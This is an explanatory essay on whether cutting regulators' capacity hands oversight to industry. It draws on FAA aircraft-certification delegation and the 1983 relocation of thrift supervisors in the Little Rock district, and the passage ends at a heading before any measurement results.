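# Whether weakening regulators hands oversight to the industries they regulate: evidence from aviation, finance, food safety and AI

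## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments control dangerous or financially risky industries largely through regulatory agencies, public bodies that write rules and check whether firms follow them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, the Department of Agriculture inspects slaughterhouses, and several agencies examine banks. An agency's regulatory capacity is the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access to information that let it check firms for itself. That capacity can erode when a legislature cuts the agency's budget, experienced staff leave, or the industry grows while the agency stays the same size.

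Many critics argue that when an agency is weakened, its work passes to the firms it was meant to watch. This is plausible, and people tend to raise it after a disaster. But a shortage of inspectors can have other results, and firms also check themselves for reasons unrelated to a shortage.

### What inspectors, examiners and certifiers do

An inspector visits a workplace and checks whether it follows the rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the traditional method in American meat plants as "poke and sniff", in which government inspectors look at carcasses and smell them. A bank examiner reads loan files, questions managers and judges whether the bank could survive losses. This continuing work is called bank supervision and is separate from writing rules. A certifier decides whether a product such as an aircraft or a drug meets the standard before anyone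 may sell it.

Regulators cannot work without information from the firms they oversee. Drug companies test their own drugs, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then review the data (MPR News, *Not just airplanes*, 2019). Even a well-funded agency sees very little firsthand. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a standard work on how states and firms share the job of regulating, cites an estimate that the United States monitored only 1 or 2 percent of "safety-related" activities at its nuclear plants each year. Reliance on firms is therefore not in itself a sign that oversight has weakened, as long as the agency can still tell when their information is wrong. That takes staff who know what to ask for and could repeat a test if they had to.

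Reliance also takes different legal forms. Under delegation, the regulator formally grants someone else the power to make findings or issue approvals on its behalf. Under self-certification, the firm declares that its product or process meets the rules and the regulator accepts the declaration, as the Federal Railroad Administration does for train conductors and engineers. In a third-party audit, a body outside both the firm and the government does the checking, though the firm often chooses and pays it.

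### The argument, step by step

The Center for Progressive Reform, a left-leaning American research group, has made this argument for years. In its *Shining Light on Regulatory Capture* (2016), Sidney Shapiro, one of its scholars, illustrates the argument with the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the BP oil spill of 2010. He says the agency had so little money that it lacked trained experts for the hardest parts of its job and came to depend on the oil industry. In his account, the result was in effect self-regulation, which made a disaster on that scale "all but inevitable".

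Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The agency's budget or staff falls relative to the work.
2. The agency misses checks, or does them late.
3. Firms take over some of the tasks, because the agency invites them to or because their products cannot reach the market until somebody does the work.
4. The agency's own people lose the practice that kept them expert. They read reports of tests instead of running tests, the veterans retire, and the recruits never learn the trade.
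5. The agency can no longer judge the firms' work well, and it cannot take the work back without hiring and training a new staff.

The last two steps distinguish this claim from an ordinary complaint about budgets. If they hold, a temporary cut can do lasting damage, because restoring the money does not restore the lost skill. According to MPR News, the acting head of the FAA told Congress that ending the agency's reliance on manufacturers' own certification tests would take nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees. That estimate indicates how much the FAA depended on industry in 2019, but it doesn't show that cuts caused the dependence, since the agency may never have employed that many people to do this work.

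Supporters of the argument emphasize different causes. Steinzor and Shapiro, in *The People's Agents and the Battle to Protect the Public*, blame regulatory failure on funding cuts and the loss of experienced staff, among other causes, more than on the agencies themselves. James Goodwin, also of the Center for Progressive Reform, told MPR News that agencies lack the resources and technology to keep up with fast-changing industries. An agency can fall behind in this way even if no one has cut its budget.

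Peter Van Doren of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, disputes most of this. He argues in the same MPR News report that delegation spread without much notice because, with a few exceptions, it worked. In a commentary for the Cato Institute after the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, he adds that a public agency with enough engineers to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive. It would also always ask for more safety than the public would pay for, because it would face scrutiny only when something went wrong. He argues that delegation lets regulation survive by making it cheaper.

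Van Doren concedes that the resulting system is "closer to laissez faire than the public realizes", which is similar to what the critics say. Both sides agree that firms do much of the checking, but they disagree about why and about whether it does harm. A good safety record does not settle whether it does harm, because nobody knows how the same industry would have fared under closer public inspection.

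### What a shortage does

In a hypothetical agency, 100 inspectors each make 40 visits a year, enough to visit each of the 4,000 sites it oversees once a year. If 30 inspectors leave, the remaining 70 make 2,800 visits, and the average interval between visits to a site grows from 12 months to about 17 (4,000 ÷ 2,800 = 1.43 years). The interval would grow by the same amount if the agency kept all 100 inspectors but the industry expanded to about 5,700 sites.

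The shortage also weakens deterrence. A firm that weighs the matter coldly compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected penalty for breaking it:

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

Suppose that a visit always uncovers a violation, the fine is $10,000, and obeying the rule costs $8,000 a year. If inspectors visit every year, the expected penalty is $10,000 and the firm obeys. If the chance of a visit falls to 70 percent, the expected penalty falls to $7,000 and the firm saves money on average by breaking the rule. To restore the original expected penalty, the agency must raise the fine by a factor of 1.43, to about $14,300. The factor is the same if visits uncover only half of violations, because both expected penalties halve.

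Stricter rules do not make up for weak enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite report a finding by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that as a standard tightens, the cost of compliance rises steeply while the expected penalty barely changes, so more firms choose to break the rule. Past some point, tightening the standard makes the overall results worse.

An agency that has lost inspectors can respond in at least seven ways, and it may combine several of them.

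| Response | In the example | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 1,200 sites go without a visit that year | Nobody |
| Shorter or remote checks | 70 inspectors still reach all 4,000 sites, with 30 percent less time for each | The regulator, less closely |
| Targeting by risk | The 1,000 most dangerous sites keep a yearly visit; the other 3,000 wait 20 months | The regulator, unevenly |
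| Backlog | Where a site needs approval to open, 1,200 applications wait | The regulator, late |
| Transfer to other governments | State or foreign inspectors make the missing visits | Another public body |
| Transfer to third parties | Sites hire outside auditors | A private body, often in the site's pay |
| Transfer to the firm | Sites inspect themselves and send in reports | The firm |

Only the last row matches the outcome critics describe, though an auditor who depends on the site for business comes close. A transfer can also tighten control. After the BP spill, the Obama administration required well operators, who had largely certified themselves, to hire independent third parties for safety checks. Some transfers bypass the regulated industry. Dooling and Potter (2024), in *Regulatory Body Shops*, find that agencies without enough staff to write their rules turn to contractors for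 help.

Which response a shortage leads to probably depends on who it hurts. When a product needs approval before sale, delays cost the manufacturer money, so it has a reason to ask for the power to approve the product itself. A firm loses nothing when an inspection is missed, so few firms will volunteer to do the inspecting. If so, agencies would transfer oversight to firms mainly where firms need permission, and leave gaps in coverage elsewhere.

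The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shows how weakly the steps in the claim can be linked. Ayres and Braithwaite note that it suffered severe staff cuts under President Reagan. It experimented with self-regulation between 1982 and 1984, but the experiments never became programmes. Instead, penalties rose. OSHA imposed no fines above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second, including 14 above $1 million. The formula implies higher penalties when an agency has fewer inspectors, but a few dozen very large fines may have changed little for an ordinary employer, and the figures do not show whether workplaces became safer.

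### Other reasons why firms check themselves

Technical complexity is the most obvious rival explanation. The people who designed a flight-control system understand it better than any outsider, and a larger budget would not fully close that gap. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* (2019) treats complexity and thin resources as separate dangers but also links them, because the FAA struggled to attract and keep engineers when companies such as Boeing paid more. Industry growth is only partly a rival explanation. It counts as capacity erosion, since the agency falls behind its work, even though nobody has taken anything away from it.

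The effect of a belief in self-regulation is harder to separate from the effect of cuts. A government that trusts firms to police themselves may cut inspectors and delegate their work to the firms in the same year. The cut and the delegation then occur together, as the critics predict, but the belief caused both and neither caused the other.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued that firms acquire regulation as they would any other product, and use it to keep out competitors. *Capturing Regulatory Reality* (2016) reassesses that theory. A captured agency may hand work to firms even if it has a large budget. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, told MPR News that one channel for capture is officials who expect to take a job in the industry in a few years.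 The Center for Progressive Reform holds that capture and underfunding reinforce each other, because underfunded agencies give way more easily to industry and industry lobbies to keep them underfunded.

The remaining explanation is that delegation can be good design. Braithwaite proposed a version of it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) and developed it with Ayres ten years later. In his model, each firm writes rules for its own circumstances, and the agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. An inspection group inside the firm enforces them. If managers overrule that group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors spend most of their time auditing the internal group, and the state can prosecute a firm for breaking the rules it wrote.

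Ayres and Braithwaite had some evidence that private inspectors can do more than public ones. In 1968 the association of American securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members; the following year the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. At one Australian drug factory, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Corporate inspectors could also slip an understrength sample into a production run to see whether the laboratory noticed, which a government inspector had no legal power to do. But Ayres and Braithwaite say plainly that firms more capable of regulating themselves "are not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively".

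Coglianese and Lazer make a related case for what they call management-based regulation, in which the government requires each firm to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, but does not prescribe a technology or a measurable result. They find that this approach suits industries where firms differ widely and the government has trouble measuring the outcome, because it leaves decisions with those who know most about the risks. It may also ease a shortage of public inspectors, though that is not the main reason to use it.

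Other scholars are less confident. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, argues that the usual enforcement tools, monitoring and threats of punishment, work poorly for overseeing a firm's judgment. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, see positive results from these strategies but do not think they are large or reliable enough to provide most environmental protection.

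Ayres and Braithwaite also address the critics' worry in their theory of self-regulation. They separate an efficiency motive, where firms can do the checking better or more cheaply, from a liquidity motive, where the government has no cash. A government short of cash may hand over the work even where public inspectors would cost society less, because the expense moves from its budget into the prices that firms charge. Ayres and Braithwaite also want the state to keep some direct inspection, to keep the internal inspectors "on their toes", and they prefer government inspectors where firms are small or where inspectors spread good ideas between firms. Their design therefore needs a competent agency, and an agency that delegates because its experts have left is not following it, even if the paperwork looks the same.

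### The dispute over intent

Some critics go further and argue that governments underfund regulators on purpose. In *Old and New Capture* (June 2016), Shapiro distinguished officials who serve the industry from officials who want to serve the public but lack the money and face too many procedural hurdles. Shapiro argued that Congress must have cut regulators' budgets to slow regulation down, because those budgets are such a small part of federal spending that cutting them saves almost nothing. This is weak evidence of intent, since legislatures often trim many small programmes at once, and an agency's duties can outgrow its budget without anyone intending it.

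*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) makes the charge more precise. It defines structural deregulation as a president's systematic undermining of an agency's ability to do its legal job, by leaving posts empty, sidelining experts, moving resources or loading staff with busywork. Unlike repealing a rule, weakening an agency this way mostly doesn't require a public procedure that opponents can challenge in court. A successor also has to spend time rebuilding the agency before governing. Freeman and Jacobs find the practice under Nixon and Reagan and, in its most extreme form, in the first Trump administration.

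There is direct evidence of intent for one official, Russell Vought. In a 2023 speech, he said he wanted the Environmental Protection Agency's funding shut down so that it would have "no bandwidth financially" to write rules against the energy industry. Fresh Air, an American radio programme, later broadcast a recording of the speech. Vought went on to run the White House budget office, and ProPublica reported in October 2025 that tens of thousands of federal dismissals and the crippling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed. The speech establishes what Vought wanted, but not what earlier Congresses wanted. Also, an official who hopes that rules will go unwritten is seeking a gap in coverage, rather than trying to have firms do the agency's work.

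Opponents of strong agencies also object on principle. *Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2016) describes a Senate workshop where conservative speakers argued that public interest groups capture agencies too and that Congress should take more control over rules. Shapiro thought the fear of capture by public interest groups was greatly overblown. The causal argument does not depend on anyone's motives, since a shortage of 30 inspectors means 1,200 fewer visits whether a budget director planned it or the inspectors all retired.

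### Four tests

The history of aviation, banking, food safety and AI can test the causal argument if each case has to answer the same questions.

The first test is timing, because it is the easiest to check. An agency must lose capacity before it transfers the work. If an agency delegated a task in a decade when its staff was growing, a later cut cannot explain the delegation, though it may explain why the agency stopped supervising the work properly. The loss and the transfer can be many years apart, because an agency loses expertise gradually.

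The next piece of evidence is the reasons officials gave in budget requests, in the explanations that accompany new rules and in internal memos. These help to distinguish the liquidity motive from the efficiency motive. They warrant some suspicion, because an agency asking for money has reason to emphasize how little it has, and one defending a delegation has reason to emphasize how efficient the delegation is.

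Stronger but rarer evidence comes from comparing places where the regulator was cut with places where it was not. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose serious accidents rise from 20 to 26 a year in a region that lost inspectors, and from 20 to 23 in a region that did not. The estimated effect of the loss is the difference between the two increases, three accidents a year, provided that accidents would have changed by the same amount in both regions if neither had lost inspectors. The same method can show whether firms took over more of the checking where inspectors left.

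Finally, the claim can be tested by results, such as deaths, illnesses, bank failures or defective products. Recorded violations are a poor measure because they fall when inspectors stop looking. Crashes and collapses are hard to hide, but they are rare, and each can have many causes. Brookings points out that in fields such as environmental regulation, a mistake may take decades to show.

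## Aviation to 2018: how manufacturers came to certify aircraft for the government

Private inspection is about as old as federal regulation in American aviation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, the first federal aviation law, made the Department of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft and pilots. Private individuals have examined, tested and inspected aircraft for the government since at least 1927, according to the history in the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). Budget cuts therefore can't explain how the practice began, though they might explain why manufacturers came to do so much of the work and why the FAA grew less able to check it.

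### Three certificates

Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, describes three approvals that an airliner needs before it enters service. The first is a type certificate, for which the manufacturer must show that the design meets hundreds of detailed rules. This usually takes about five years, during which the manufacturer sends the FAA drawings, analyses and test reports, and builds a prototype for ground and flight tests. For the second, a production certificate, the FAA reviews the factory, its processes and its quality controls to judge whether the company can reproduce the design reliably. Finally, each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires an inspection to confirm that the aircraft matches the certified design.

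The FAA has kept some powers for itself. Its policy barred private parties from issuing type and production certificates, writing rules, or taking enforcement action against manufacturers and airlines, according to *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But a type certificate rests on many separate findings that a part or system complies with a rule, and private engineers can make most of them. Private inspectors can also check finished aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates.

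When a private engineer approves a report, the FAA can examine all the data, spot-check a few calculations, or accept the report at face value, according to *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department. So when critics say that manufacturers do 90 percent of certification, they mean roughly 90 percent of the findings. How much control the FAA keeps depends on which findings it reserves for its own staff and how closely it reviews the rest.

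### Individual designees and the first company programmes

In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, began to appoint designees, private individuals authorized to act for the government. Designated engineering representatives judged whether designs met the rules, manufacturing inspectors checked parts, and pilot examiners tested pilots. Many of the engineers worked for the manufacturers whose designs they judged. The FAA holds that designees are legally distinct from their employers when they make a finding, and it can withdraw their authority at any time for any reason. Congress wrote the power to delegate into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which also created the FAA.

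By then the government had begun delegating to whole companies. The aircraft industry was growing fast in the 1950s, and the agency lacked the resources to certify every small aeroplane, engine and propeller, so in 1956 it let approved manufacturers certify their own. The FAA says the agency also wanted to use these companies' experience and knowledge. Both motives that Ayres and Braithwaite identify, a shortage of public money and the greater efficiency of private checking, were present from the start.

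To reduce delays, the FAA began in 1965 to let approved airlines, repair stations and manufacturers issue supplemental type certificates, which cover changes to an existing design. In 1978 it also let airlines and repair stations carry out major repairs using data it had not approved.

Organisations that lose little by waiting for approval may not want the power to grant it themselves. When the FAA later proposed to let outside organisations approve parachute operations, the United States Parachute Association objected because it feared liability for the approvals it would issue. The FAA left parachuting out.

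### More designees, few more staff

After an airliner crash killed 273 people in 1979, the Secretary of Transportation asked a committee under the National Academy of Sciences to examine certification. The committee reported in 1980 that delegation was sound, but that FAA staff were falling so far behind the manufacturers' engineers in technical competence that their oversight was becoming superficial. It accepted that the FAA would always have far fewer engineers than a manufacturer, but wanted them to be able to "ask the right questions", in the words of the National Academies report, and challenge the industry when necessary.

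GAO found little improvement 13 years later. Its *Aircraft Certification* (1993) concluded that the FAA had relied more and more on manufacturers "in response to an escalating workload", and that FAA staff no longer did critical tasks such as approving test plans. A month later, Kenneth Mead, GAO's director for transportation issues, told a House subcommittee that in 1980 there were about three designees working on new airliner designs for each FAA engineer or test pilot responsible for certifying them (Mead 1993, *Aircraft Certification*). By 1992 there were 11.

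The table lists these counts with later ones from GAO and from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the later counts cover wider groups.

| Year | FAA staff | Designees | Share of work delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 89 engineers and test pilots for airliner designs | 299 | 70 to 75 percent (early 1980s) |
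| 1992 | 117 engineers and test pilots for airliner designs | 1,287 | 95 percent (Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989) |
| 2004 | About 4,100 inspection staff in all fields | About 13,600 in all fields, including 4,945 medical examiners | More than 90 percent |
| 2015 | About 700 engineers and 250 inspectors | About 80 companies, each with its own staff of approvers | About 90 percent (one manufacturer) |

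During the 1980s, the FAA's certification staff grew by 31 percent and the number of designees grew by 330 percent, so the growth in delegation was not caused by a cut in headcount. But as delegation rose, the FAA's capacity fell relative to its workload. Boeing officials told GAO that certifying a new design took up to five times as much work as at the start of the jet age in the late 1950s, and they expected to submit twice as many test reports and analyses for the 777 as for the 747-400. FAA engineers also had to monitor aircraft already in service and help write new rules, and the agency ranked both duties above certifying new designs.

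The 747-400 provides more direct evidence. An internal FAA study found that the agency's engineers did not understand the aircraft's flight management system, which runs its navigation and monitors other systems, so they left approval of the whole system to Boeing's designees. They also handed over key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, that the FAA had reserved for its own staff on earlier projects. In this case the lack of expertise came before the transfer of work to Boeing, as the critics' argument requires.

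It is less clear why the engineers lacked the expertise. The technology was new, and outsiders would have struggled with it under any budget. But the FAA had given its staff little training in new technologies since 1980, and officials said budget constraints had kept them from acting on a 1987 plan to improve training. Of the 12 engineers responsible for approving aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one attended a software course in fiscal years 1990 to 1992.

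The FAA was also losing experienced engineers. In one Seattle branch, the share of engineers with at least six years of FAA certification experience fell from 58 percent in 1987 to about 17 percent in 1993. Officials attributed the turnover largely to the lack of a technical career path, since engineers had to leave the certification unit to be promoted, a problem that a larger budget would not necessarily have fixed.

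An internal FAA review in 1989 concluded that the agency was already delegating as much as it could properly manage. Over the next three and a half years, the number of designees rose by an average of 90 a year, and the number of FAA certification staff by three. After GAO's criticism, the agency set firmer limits on delegation, and by May 1996, according to GAO, it had issued guidance on which functions its own staff must carry out.

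### What the ODA rule changed

By the time the FAA rewrote the system in 2005, designees already did about nine-tenths of the certification work. The new programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), mainly changed who chose and supervised them. The company is the ODA holder, and a group of at least two people inside it, called the unit, makes findings and issues approvals for the FAA. Unit members are company employees, and the FAA does not count them as its own appointees.

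The FAA said the industry's needs were growing faster than the agency's resources. It also said that supervising an organisation took less effort than supervising many individuals, which would free its staff for the tasks most critical to safety. It cited GAO's 1993 report as evidence that certification work had increased fivefold over 50 years. In Mead's testimony, the fivefold figure is the Boeing officials' upper estimate of the increase for a single new design since the late 1950s. The number the FAA used to justify the programme may therefore have come from a company that stood to gain from it.

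Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer who opposed the change, described the older system in a paper he wrote after the two 737 MAX crashes. Under that system, Dostert, in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, recalls, Boeing would recommend an engineer, and FAA engineers would watch the candidate's work and judge their competence and ethics before granting any authority. They gave more authority to those they trusted more. The main differences between the two systems are these:

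| | Individual engineering representatives | ODA unit members |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The company nominates and the FAA appoints | The company appoints, once the FAA has approved its selection process |
| Who supervises them | FAA engineers | The company's ODA managers |
| What the FAA sees | The work of each person, through direct contact | The company's procedures and a sample of its work, through a yearly visit and an audit every two years |
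| What the FAA can do about bad work | Withdraw the person's authority | Withdraw authority, or seek penalties if the company breaks its own procedures manual |

The last row shows a gain for the FAA, because under most earlier company programmes, breaking the procedures manual did not violate the regulations. The agency also continued to review project plans and could reserve particular findings for its own staff.

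Of the 36 parties that commented on the proposal, 11 supported it and 14 opposed it, including two unions with members at the FAA. Several commenters said that the agency should hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the programme used no money that could have paid for them. One commenter predicted that oversight of "systems" would become less technical and in time less safe. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association wanted the FAA to withdraw further, and objected to it reviewing individual unit members at all. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association announced its support for the final rule the day before publication, calling it "a win-win situation" for the agency and industry (GAMA, 2005).

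The FAA also insisted that ODA did not introduce "any type of self-certification". That is legally correct, because a unit acts with the government's authority, which the government can revoke. In practice, the distinction depends on whether unit members can disagree with their employer and whether the FAA hears about it when they do. Dostert writes that Boeing required its unit members to get permission before contacting the agency. He also reports that a local FAA office told the manager of General Electric's ODA that unit members should not call, because the office lacked the resources to answer their questions. If so, a shortage of staff limited what the FAA could learn even from people acting on its behalf.

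### Oversight after the rollout

The FAA finished moving companies to ODA in November 2009. A year later there were 84 authorisations, and the number of individual engineering representatives had fallen from 2,725 in 2004 to 2,052. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that a company could normally choose its own unit members without FAA agreement after two years, or sooner if it had shown that it could choose them well. Its auditors visited five FAA offices and found that only three checked candidates against the agency's database of past performance.

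In one case from that audit, a unit member found that an aircraft's fuel system met the rules, although FAA engineers said he had ignored part of them. The engineers insisted that the manufacturer remove his authority. The manufacturer disagreed and suspended him only after nearly a year of discussions. He kept approving data for the FAA throughout that time, even though the agency had the legal power to stop him.

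Some of these weaknesses predated ODA. The auditors also looked at FAA audits from 2005 to 2008, under the earlier company programmes, and found 45 cases in which the agency had not carefully reviewed a certification plan in advance. In one, a manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component.

By 2015 the FAA's remaining checks were limited. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined six oversight teams and found that 70 of their 159 engineers and inspectors had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. The six companies had 411 unit members at suppliers' plants, and the FAA had reviewed the work of 16. One inspector responsible for nearly 400 people reviewed nine, partly for lack of resources and travel money. The auditors' statistician would have wanted almost 60 reviewed. About half of the 123 findings from audits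 at five of the companies concerned minor matters, such as a company using its marketing name on a technical document.

Companies had taken over the findings, and these figures show that the government then left much of their work unchecked. The FAA could not say how large its staff shortage was, because its staffing model treated all ODA companies alike and left out the office of about 40 people that oversaw Boeing. Poor management also contributed, since teams disagreed about the minimum requirement. Almond argues from such audits in *After the Max* that FAA supervision fell short of American obligations under international aviation law, which the FAA helps to enforce by inspecting other countries' regulators.

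In its reply to the 2015 audit, the FAA wrote that the "ever expanding magnitude" of the industry required it to delegate still more, and that production would otherwise suffer unacceptable delays. Dostert rejects this explanation, saying that the Seattle office certified the 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 with fewer people than it had after the MAX crashes, and that the FAA added staff elsewhere instead of asking Congress for more engineers to check designs. His history supports the view that managers chose to delegate, but it doesn't show that such a small office could have done the work itself, since designees handled 95 percent of it on the 747-400. The FAA has kept to its position. According to the National Air Transportation Association's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a November 2025 order still moves work from individual designees to organisations, on the grounds that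 organisations are more efficient to manage.

### Congress and the manufacturers, 2012 and 2018

Congress also pushed the FAA to delegate. Section 312 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to review aircraft certification and to recommend ways to improve efficiency and reduce costs, as the repair stations' trade association summarised it (ARSA, 2012). That May, a joint FAA-industry committee responded by asking the agency to make "full utilization" of delegation a priority and extend it to "low-risk or routine" work such as noise tests, emissions tests and maintenance instructions. The committee also asked for enough training and resources to keep oversight strong.

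The FAA's *Detailed Implementation Plan* (2013) adopted these recommendations. The agency had drawn up its action plan for ODA with two manufacturers' associations, and a joint team set measures of success that included how long the FAA took to do its part in selecting unit members. Dostert also disputes the case for the plan and says the FAA gave Congress false figures showing a rise in certification projects. The missed inspections of 2014 came a year after the agency committed to delegating more.

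The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further. Elias identifies two provisions that directed the FAA to streamline certification and reduce delays, in part by making full use of its power to delegate. Before the act, the agency could keep any finding it wished. According to Dostert, the act required the FAA to leave a finding to any ODA unit with the authority to make it, unless the agency could prove a need to keep it. An overstretched office would find that hard to prove, because it would first have to study the design closely enough to identify a specific concern.

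Manufacturers had lobbied for this change. AVweb reported that at a House hearing, a Boeing vice president thanked the FAA for delegating more, and an executive of Textron Aviation, which makes smaller aircraft, asked it to delegate still more. Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles of the *New York Times* later investigated how the 2018 language became law. According to *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, they found that lawmakers and lobbyists worked from a report Boeing had written, and that Boeing and its allies helped persuade Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, where the company builds aircraft, to introduce part of the text. The act also set up an industry-centred group to review the FAA's performance and make recommendations about its employees' pay. Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer, told the reporters that the act had "mandated regulatory capture".

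This episode fits capture better than a simple staffing shortage, though the two may have worked together. Leaders of four of the six oversight teams in the 2015 audit were worried about staffing and had a backlog of projects awaiting approval. Manufacturers also complained to Congress mainly about delays. A better-staffed FAA might have given them less to complain about, but they would still have saved money by making more decisions themselves. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX under the earlier rules, and Congress repealed both provisions in December 2020, after the crashes.

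### The safety record

For most of this period, aircraft designs were safe and manufacturers deserved much of the credit. Mead reported that 173 airliners worldwide were lost in accidents between 1983 and 1992. Investigators had established the cause of 122 of these accidents. They traced 16 (13 percent) to the aircraft's design, systems or structure, and 84 to crew errors. In its 2004 review, GAO found no systematic safety problems connected with the FAA's weak oversight of designees. Even Dostert writes of "unprecedented safety" in the decade after the FAA expanded delegation for the 787, though he thinks this safety record made the agency complacent.

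This counts against any claim that delegation quickly makes flying dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the FAA could safely stop checking. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many of those lost between 1983 and 1992 were older designs that the FAA had certified when it did more of the work itself. Problems were also less likely to come to light in programmes the FAA did not evaluate, and it evaluated only six of its 18 designee programmes in the seven years to 2004.

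Closer FAA involvement did not always help either. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing. Thai investigators found that neither flight nor wind-tunnel tests had verified the assumptions about deployment at high speed. The FAA had certified the 767 in 1982, when its own staff still did at least a quarter of certification work. The American representative on the investigation told GAO that the FAA had added little value in that case.

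### Europe's approvals and fees

Comparing the FAA with European authorities partly tests how much money matters. In 1992 GAO reported that several European authorities charged manufacturers for certification, while the FAA charged nothing and relied on designees who worked for the manufacturers. Industry bore much of the cost in both systems, but in Europe its money could pay for government engineers. An authority that bills for each project can also expand when its workload grows, whereas the FAA must ask Congress for funds.

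European regulators charged fees but still relied on manufacturers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which began work in 2003, charges applicants for its services and also issues design organisation approvals. A company with such an approval can classify changes to its designs as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. It does so under its own approval, whereas an ODA unit uses authority delegated by the government.

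Congress wanted something similar and in 2003 told the FAA to plan for certified design organisations. The FAA expected their privileges to resemble those of its delegated companies, but GAO noted that the agency would need more formal procedures to revoke a certificate than to end a delegation. Paying for more government engineers might improve the FAA's ability to judge manufacturers' work, which the National Academy in 1980 and GAO in 1993 both identified as the weak point. But European practice suggests that it would not by itself end the reliance on manufacturers.

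## Savings and loans, 1983 to 1986: what happened when the supervisors left

Every American aircraft manufacturer answers to the same FAA, so nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved if the agency had been better staffed. Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, allow such a comparison. They take deposits and traditionally lend the money to home buyers. Twelve regional offices supervised them in the early 1980s, and in 1983 one office lost most of its supervisors while the other eleven kept theirs.

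Kandrac and Schlusche, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used this accident to measure the effects of supervision. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), they found that once oversight fell, thrifts took more risk and were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the government's insurance fund more. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), gives detailed figures for the same conclusions.

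### Two agents for nearly 500 thrifts

In 1980 thrifts held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions and about half of the country's mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington regulated federally chartered thrifts, and two separate groups, examiners and supervisors, checked them. Examiners, who were federal employees, searched a thrift's books for technical violations. They had no authority to judge what a loan was worth or to demand that the thrift write it down. Supervisors had more discretion. They visited thrifts, assessed the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems.

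The supervisors worked for the regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts themselves owned. In a 2017 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche attribute the examiners' narrow role to lobbying by the thrifts' trade association, which blamed many failures in the Great Depression on examiners having too much discretion. The industry therefore had some influence over its own oversight long before the supervisors resigned.

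The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its office had been in Little Rock since 1932. Texas had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s. Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence declined after Senator John McClellan, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, died in 1977. The Board approved the move in 1983, citing Dallas's better transport links.

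There had been warnings about losing staff. GAO's *Anticipated Benefits of Moving Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock* (1981) reviewed how many employees would move and the effects of losing the rest, and concluded that other considerations outweighed the benefits of moving. Joseph Settle, the president of the Little Rock bank, told the Board's chairman that supervisors had skills "not routinely available in any job market".

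The office moved in September 1983, a few months after the approval, and offered employees little help with relocation. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Almost all of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, worked in the field. They split the 550,000-square-mile district between them at the Red River and were together responsible for nearly 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor was normally responsible for no more than three thrifts.

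Fewer of the federal examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent the following year, while the national average held steady. That figure understates the decline, because most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days. In fiscal year 1984, 43 percent of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22 percent nationwide.

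Rebuilding was slow. At the end of 1983 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, ordered staff cuts as part of the Reagan administration's effort to shrink government. The order reportedly discouraged recruitment, and the district needed an exemption to hire more examiners. Oversight stayed weak for at least two years.

### Measuring the change

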